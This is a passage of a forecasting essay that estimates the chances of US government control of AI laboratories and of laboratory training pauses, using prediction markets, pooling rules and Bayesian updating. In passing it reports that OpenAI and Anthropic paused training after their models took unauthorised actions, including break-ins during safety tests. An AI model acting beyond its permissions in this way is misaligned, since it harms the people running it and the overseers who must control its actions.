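| Operational control of any private AI company or project (Kalshi) | Before 2030 | 37% in March 2026, 40% in early June 2026 |
| Dominant control of Anthropic or its major technologies (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 23% in September 2025 |
| "Soft" nationalisation of xAI (Manifold) | By 1 January 2030 | Apparently 55% in January 2025 |
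| "Hard" nationalisation of xAI (Manifold) | By 1 January 2030 | Apparently 30% in January 2025 |

Kalshi's question covers one more year than Metaculus's, which explains nearly half of the gap between their forecasts. Metaculus's 23% chance over the two and a half years from June 2026 implies about 10% a year. At that rate, the chance before 2030 would be 31%, nine points below Kalshi's figure. The wording probably doesn't explain the rest, because Kalshi's "operational control" sounds at least as strict as Metaculus's "control" and should, if anything, make its figure lower.

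Thin trading is a better explanation. Octagon AI, a site that publishes automated summaries of prediction markets, recorded the 40% price when traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, worth at most $419 in payouts. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returned to 43% two days later, and no known news explains either move. The three-point rise between March and June therefore means very little. A distant deadline also tends to keep prices too close to 50%. Metaculus had 82 forecasters on its question in autumn 2025, a modest number but a better basis for an estimate.

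The Manifold figures are hard to reconcile with the others. In autumn 2025 Metaculus' 20% implied a chance of about 26% that the government would take control of *any* American AI company before 2030. Manifold's 23% for Anthropic alone would leave a chance of only about 3% that the government would take control of OpenAI, Google or another company but not Anthropic. Only 14 people had traded on the Anthropic question. The 30% for "hard" nationalisation of xAI looks even less plausible, because American governments have almost never taken ownership of a healthy company.

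Real-money traders gave a much lower figure for SpaceX, which has since bought xAI. The investment writer Ryan Vanzo reports that the odds of SpaceX being nationalised by January 2027 fell from about 11% in August 2025 to roughly 4%, though he warns that trading was light. The shorter time remaining could explain the fall, because at a constant hazard rate the odds would have dropped from 11% to 4% by about July 2026.

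### An early forecast of regulation

One forecast of government policy towards AI laboratories can already be checked. In 2023, a workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report any run using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

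If the order counts as a yes, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule. If a federal requirement had to still be in force at the start of 2026 to count, the answer was no and the score is 0.02. The phrase "by 2026" allows either reading.

Biden's order relied on the government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act, so it needed no vote in Congress. Anyone who based a forecast on the chance of a new law would have missed this route. Using an order also made the requirement easy to cancel, and it lasted less than 15 months.

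### How far the US government went in 2026

In March 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, after the company refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

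The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon responded by ending its purchases from the company rather than taking control of it. A forecaster could count this as strong evidence that officials will punish a laboratory that refuses them. It is weaker evidence that they will take one over, since they chose a different remedy in an open conflict.

The government came closer to direct control on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export directive applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline that day and complained that the directive hadn't specified the security concern (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Ten days earlier,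 Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government checks of advanced models before release, so a forecaster relying on that order would have expected something much milder.

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, while a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

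*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 5 June that Trump was also open to partial government ownership of AI companies, as was the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Trump spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution". Agreement between two such different politicians makes a government stake more plausible, and the Intel deal shows that the administration can arrange one quickly. But a stake like the one in Intel would give the government no operational control.

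By autumn the administration seemed to prefer cooperation. The Associated Press reported on 4 October 2026 that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*). Trump put Clayton, the national intelligence director, in charge of a task force to coordinate federal work on AI.

Reports in December suggested that officials had been more involved than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, sometimes slows unreleased models, and that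 the administration had rejected or pulled back several.

The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story, includes that statement alongside reports that laboratories had paused their cryptography research under pressure from the agency. Both could be true, because a pause in one sensitive field needn't slow AI as a whole. The extent of the pressure remains uncertain.

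The next table compares these actions with Kalshi's wording and with a looser question about whether the government directed any of a laboratory's work.

| Action in 2026 | "Operational control" of a company or project | Direction of any of a laboratory's work |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designations, March | No | Probably not |
| Voluntary checks before release, June | No | Arguable |
| Export order, June | Probably not | Yes |
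| Interest in public stakes, June | No | No |
| Reported request to pause some mathematics | Probably not | Yes, if laboratories complied because of pressure |

The government's actions met the threshold for the looser question by June at the latest, and the forecast for another such intervention before 2029 should be close to 100%. Several events that year came close to qualifying under Kalshi's wording, but none clearly did.

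The near misses mostly fit the soft nationalisation argument. Officials used export law, purchasing rules and private requests, and they withdrew the export order once their concerns were met. Some supporters of the argument also claim that American officials wouldn't slow frontier research unless China agreed to do the same. The reported request to pause mathematics fits that claim less well. One reported reason for the request was that China might steal the results, so competition with China can also be a reason to pause research.

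The evidence from 2026 supports different estimates for different degrees of control. A government stake in a frontier laboratory has become a serious possibility. Operational control is less likely, because officials have so far got much of what they wanted without it. Metaculus' 23% therefore looks more reasonable than Kalshi's 40%. The estimate for nationalisation against a company's wishes should be far lower, probably no more than a few percent before 2029, because the government would need a new law or have to rely on a very weak legal claim.

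Secrecy makes all these estimates less certain. If the NSA has already blocked the release of several models, the public record understates how often the government intervenes, and a forecasting question resolved from news reports could stay open long after the event. Reuters has also reported that the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and let it see important findings first. If adopted, these rules would let officials control who could do one kind of research at every American laboratory, but the Kalshi contract would probably not pay out.

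## How should the estimates be combined and revised?

Different forecasting methods usually give different probabilities. For a laboratory pause during 2026, formulas applied to the same record, which contains no earlier pauses, gave 27%, 9% and 0.9%. A forecaster who needs a single figure has to pool these estimates, and two reasonable pooling rules give results that differ by a factor of about two.

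The plain average of the three estimates is about 12%. The other common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The estimates have odds of 0.370, 0.099 and 0.0091. The cube root of their product is 0.069, which is a probability of about 6.5%.

### What each rule assumes

A plain average is correct when the estimates come from rival theories and the forecaster thinks each theory is equally likely to be right. These three estimates mostly fit that case, because they make incompatible assumptions about when the record starts and how unlikely a pause was to begin with. This favours the plain average of 12% over 6.5%.

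Equal weights are harder to defend. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* argued that a selection of models can often do much better than an unweighted average of them all, since some fit the case badly and others nearly duplicate each other. The 27% and the 9% come from the same formula with different starting dates, so an equal average gives that formula two-thirds of the weight. If the formula gets half the weight, split equally between its two versions, and the 0.9% gets the other half, the average falls to about 9.5%.

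The geometric mean is better suited to several people who have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently. Dietrich and List (2014) defend it in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* by appealing to external Bayesianity, the requirement that a group reach the same answer whether it takes in new shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose some news should multiply everyone's odds of a pause by four. With the geometric mean, the pooled estimate becomes 22% in either order. With the plain average, it becomes 36% if the group pools first and 31% if each member updates first. For rival theories, 36% is the right answer, because the news also makes the theories that gave a pause a high probability more credible. Updating each theory and then averaging with the old weights gives 31% because it ignores this change in credibility.

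The geometric mean is also more sensitive than the plain average to very low estimates. If the 0.9% had been 0.01%, the plain average would still be 12%, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.5% to 1.5%. This sensitivity is useful if the low forecaster knows something the others don't, but harmful if they are overconfident, which is a serious risk with first-time events. A single estimate of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, and such estimates were common in the long-range study of nuclear proliferation. The median, 9% in this example, is safer because it doesn't depend on how extreme the low estimates are.

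When a question has more than two outcomes, taking the geometric mean of the odds for each outcome separately can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to no pause, 15% to a short one and 5% to a long one, while another gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The combined estimates are 62%, 22% and 13%, which add up to only 97%. Dietrich and List's version avoids this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescaling the results to total 100%.

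### What research on pooling has found

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the plain average or the median. The geometric mean also scored better than both on roughly 850 resolved Metaculus questions. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores there more than changing the averaging method did.

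*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with AI forecasters, pooled the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of language models and checked whether each pair could match a third model that was better than either. The plain average did so for 6.2% of pairs and the geometric mean of the odds for 4.6%. With weights chosen from past results, the figures rose to 28.1% for averaging probabilities and 7.5% for combining the logarithms of the odds. Neither rule is therefore best everywhere. Learning the weights took hundreds of resolved questions, which nobody has for first-time events, so a forecaster would have to borrow weights from ordinary questions and hope that they carry over.

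Adding more forecasters helps mainly when they make different mistakes. Ten people who have all read the same market price, for example, may add little more than one of them would. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve a combined estimate more than a stronger one who duplicates the others.

### Why pushing the pool towards the extremes is risky

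Pooled forecasts are often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two causes. First, random errors near 0% or 100% have more room towards the middle, so they pull the average towards 50%. Second, each forecaster stays nearer 50% because they know that others have information they lack, and averaging preserves this caution even though the group as a whole has more information. The usual remedy, extremizing, moves the pooled figure closer to 0% or 100%.

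Whether a pooled forecast should be more extreme than the individual forecasts depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two people each see one flip land heads, so by the rule of succession each gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. If they saw the same flip, the pooled probability should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the group has seen two heads, and the pooled probability should be 3/4.

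Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved that extremizing, or moving the average forecast away from the prior, can help even when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps, provided that each new piece of evidence tends to add less than the last. For two forecasters, averaging guarantees at least 71% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could achieve. Extremizing raises this guarantee to 76%, but the aggregator has to know the prior.

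That condition is the main difficulty with first-time events. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) points out that "extreme" should mean far from the base rate, not far from 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. Suppose a forecaster moves the pooled 6.5% for a pause away from the base rate, increasing the distance by half in log odds. If the forecaster uses a base rate of 50%, the estimate drops to 1.8%. With a base rate of 1%, it rises to 15%. Forecasters who disagree about the base rate of pauses may therefore disagree even about whether to raise or lower the estimate.

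Forecasters also share most of their evidence, since they all look at the same years without a pause. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. For a first-time event, it seems better not to extremize the pooled figure.

### Revising an estimate when news arrives

Suppose a forecaster gives a pause a 10% chance, and then a laboratory's chief executive says publicly that development is moving too fast. The forecaster judges that such a statement is four times as likely if a pause is coming as if one is not. Her prior odds are 1 to 9. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies them by four to get 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31%.

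Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 similar situations, 100 lead to a pause and 900 don't. If executives make the statement before 40% of pauses and in 10% of the other situations, she will hear it 40 times before a pause and 90 times without one. A pause therefore follows 40 of the 130 statements, or 31%.

Estimating the factor of four is the hard part. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, uses an easier case, in which a central bank official has voiced concern about unemployment three times as often before interest rate cuts as at other times. Someone who starts at even odds and hears him voice that concern should raise the probability of a cut to 75%. No laboratory has paused often enough for anyone to calculate such a ratio from its leaders' past statements, so the forecaster has to estimate how often they would say the same thing with no pause in mind.

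Executives might well call for a slower pace often, whether to influence legislation, reassure their staff or slow down rivals. All the frontier companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026, so the signatures didn't help predict which of them would pause.

Reassurances need equally careful reading. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic's earlier reassurance applied only if the company followed its own safety guardrails.

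Another mistake is to count a repeated statement as new evidence. If a second executive makes the same statement independently, the odds quadruple again, to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If the second executive is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 31%.

### Signals that cost something

A company's statement is better evidence when making it would harm a company that didn't mean it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways in which a signal about AI can be costly in this sense. The laboratory examples here are illustrations.

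- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be costly to break, such as OpenAI's written promise to pause at the "Critical" level.
- With a sunk cost, the company pays at the start whatever happens later, for example by building a testing facility.
- With an installment cost, it commits itself to paying in future, for example by accepting continuing checks on how it uses its chips.
- With a reducible cost, it pays at the start but can earn some of the money back, as when safety research also makes its products more reliable.

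*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested all four mechanisms in experiments on international relations. Each made signals more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. A credible signal can still be unreliable, so a forecaster also needs to know whether companies that send such signals follow through.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, and the scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. A written commitment should therefore carry more weight in an estimate for some companies than for others, and more still if outsiders can check it.

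An action is stronger evidence of a coming pause when it would disrupt a laboratory that won't pause much more than one that will. This difference matters more than the size of the disruption. Moving a hundred engineers from building models to safety work would seriously disrupt a laboratory in the middle of a large training run. It would disrupt a laboratory about to stop the run much less, because some of those engineers would otherwise have less to do. If 30% of laboratories that are about to pause move staff this way, and only 5% of the others do, news of such a move multiplies the odds of a pause by six and raises a 10% estimate to 40%.

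Signals that involve the largest sacrifices tend to become public too late to help predict a decision. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported OpenAI's pause and its shift of resources to safety at the same time. Amodei's essay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, but the same essay announced it, so nobody could have used the essay to predict it. Postponed product launches or cancelled orders for computing power might give earlier warning, although both also have ordinary commercial explanations.

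### After the first occurrence

Once a pause has happened, Laplace's rule gives a higher probability of another. If 2016 to 2026 count as 11 yearly trials with one pause, the probability for 2027 is (1 + 1)/(11 + 2) = 2/13, or about 15%, up from 8% a year earlier. Under other formulas, the same event changes the estimate by very different amounts.

| Formula | Chance for 2026, after ten years without a pause | Chance for 2027, after a year with one |
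|---|---|---|
| Continuous formula, from OpenAI's founding | 9% | 16% |
| Laplace | 8% | 15% |
| Jeffreys | 5% | 13% |
| Davidson, *f* = 1% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Haldane, even odds on "never" | 0.7% | 15% |

Haldane's estimate rises more than twentyfold because a single pause rules out the possibility that pauses never happen. Davidson's only doubles, to 1.8%, because starting with one imaginary pause in a hundred trials gives the prior far more weight than 11 real years. A forecaster who finds 1.8% absurdly low after the events of 2026 was probably less sure of the initial 1% than the formula implied. Starting with a tenth of an imaginary pause in ten trials, which is also 1%, would have given 5%.

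All these formulas treat years as independent, so they may underestimate the chance for 2027. Research on how policies spread suggests that one organisation's decision often changes how likely others are to make the same one. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry found in 1990 that an American state was more likely to adopt a lottery when more of its neighbours already had one. Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve found in 1997 that a defence against hostile takeovers spread quickly between companies that shared directors, while generous severance deals for executives spread slowly among companies in the same area. AI laboratories recruit from each other and watch each other's safety policies closely, so a practice could spread quickly among them.

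Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied smoking restrictions in 675 American cities and distinguished four ways policies spread: learning from others' results, competition, imitation and coercion by a higher level of government. Competition could make pauses less likely to spread, because a laboratory might see a rival's halt as a chance to get ahead. Learning could make them more or less likely to spread. For example, OpenAI's quick restart of its largest run may have made pausing look less dangerous to its rivals.

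Two laboratories can pause training at around the same time without one causing the other to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, presents Anthropic as the follower, but according to Liu, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins during its own safety tests in July, and in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by both companies' models. Similar incidents could therefore explain both pauses. Anthropic's pause had also lasted several weeks when it became public, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced anything. A pause at a laboratory that had no incident of its own would be much better evidence that pauses spread from one laboratory to another.

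The 15% could also be too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused partly to install safeguards, and a laboratory that now has them may not need to stop again. Suppose the chance of a pause is 60% in a year with a serious incident and 5% in a year without one. If the forecaster gives another serious incident a 40% chance in 2027, the chance of a pause is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 27%. If she thinks the new safeguards have cut the chance of an incident to 10%, the chance of a pause is 10.5%.

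OpenAI's new monitoring rules make some brief halt in 2027 almost certain, so 15% is far too low if the question counts any pause. It is a more sensible starting point for a halt of a month or more, although the 2026 record may contain only one such event, Anthropic's delay, or none if a delay doesn't count as a halt.

### When the forecast affects the decision

Publishing a forecast can change the chance of the event. Suppose a government takeover would have a 30% chance if nobody published a forecast, but companies frightened by a published forecast would make concessions that lower the chance by five points for every ten points in the forecast. Publishing 30% would lower the chance to 15%, so the forecast would be wrong because companies had believed it. Publishing 20% would lower the chance to 20%, so the forecast would be correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg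 and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one forecast stays correct after it is published, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in people's reactions.

More than one published forecast may look accurate afterwards. In an assurance game between two laboratories, each slows down if it thinks the other has a better than even chance of doing so. If both believe a published forecast that gives a slowdown a 5% chance, both will continue, and if both believe one that gives it 95%, both will slow down. A forecaster can't find the right probability by studying the laboratories alone, because the outcome depends partly on what she publishes. She should at least say whether her figure allows for people's reactions to it.

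People who can both make the decision and bet on it create a different problem. An employee with the authority to stop a training run could buy 5,000 contracts at 10 cents each, announce a one-day safety pause and collect $5,000 on a $500 stake. The company would bear the cost of the pause, which might be far more than the employee's profit. Paying out only for pauses of at least 30 days would make this much harder. Someone who wanted to conceal a planned pause could also sell contracts to keep the price low, which costs little in a thin market.

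An unexplained jump in price may mean that an insider is trading. A forecaster can weigh this evidence by asking how often such jumps happen for no reason. The price of Kalshi's thinly traded contract on government control has moved nine points and back for no known reason, so another move of that size should hardly change anyone's estimate.

### Keeping a set of forecasts consistent

A short routine catches many of these problems:

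1. Write resolution criteria at several strengths, such as a pause of any length, of at least a week and of at least 30 days.
2. Give each estimate a range, and record which formula, set of past cases or judgment produced each end of it.
3. Check that no event is more likely than a looser version of it, and that no deadline is more likely than a later one.
4. Write down which events would change the estimate, and what the new figure would be.

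The forecasts in the next table are invented, and the forecaster makes them on 1 January 2027. Her first version contains three contradictions.

| Forecast | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| Pause of 30 days or more in 2027, if there is an incident | 60% | 30% |
| Pause of 30 days or more in 2027 | 25% | 17% |
| Pause of 30 days or more before 2029 | 45% | 31% |
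| Pause of a week or more in 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| Pause of a week or more before 2029 | 35% | 64% |

A later deadline can't make a pause less likely, but her chance of a pause of a week or more falls from 40% by the end of 2027 to 35% by the end of 2028. A 30-day pause also lasts at least a week, so it can't have a 45% chance before 2029 when the shorter one has 35%. Her 50% chance of an incident and 60% chance of a long pause after one give a 30% chance that both happen, which is more than her 25% for a long pause from any cause.

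Arithmetic can show that her estimates contradict each other, but not which ones to change. She could remove the last contradiction by raising 25% to 30%. But when she checks the basis for the 60%, she realizes she was thinking of summer 2026, when OpenAI's general halt lasted only two weeks. She lowers it to 30% and adds a 4% chance of a long pause in a year without an incident. The total for 2027 is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 17%. Assuming the same chance in 2028, the figure for both years is 1 − 0.83², or 31%. By the same method, a 40% chance of a shorter pause in each year becomes 1 − 0.6², or 64%, over two years.

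She can also use the repaired version to update her estimates when news arrives. If a serious incident happens early in 2027, her estimate of a long pause that year should rise from 17% to about 30%. If she is inclined to say 70%, she should work out what she has learned beyond the fact that an incident occurred.
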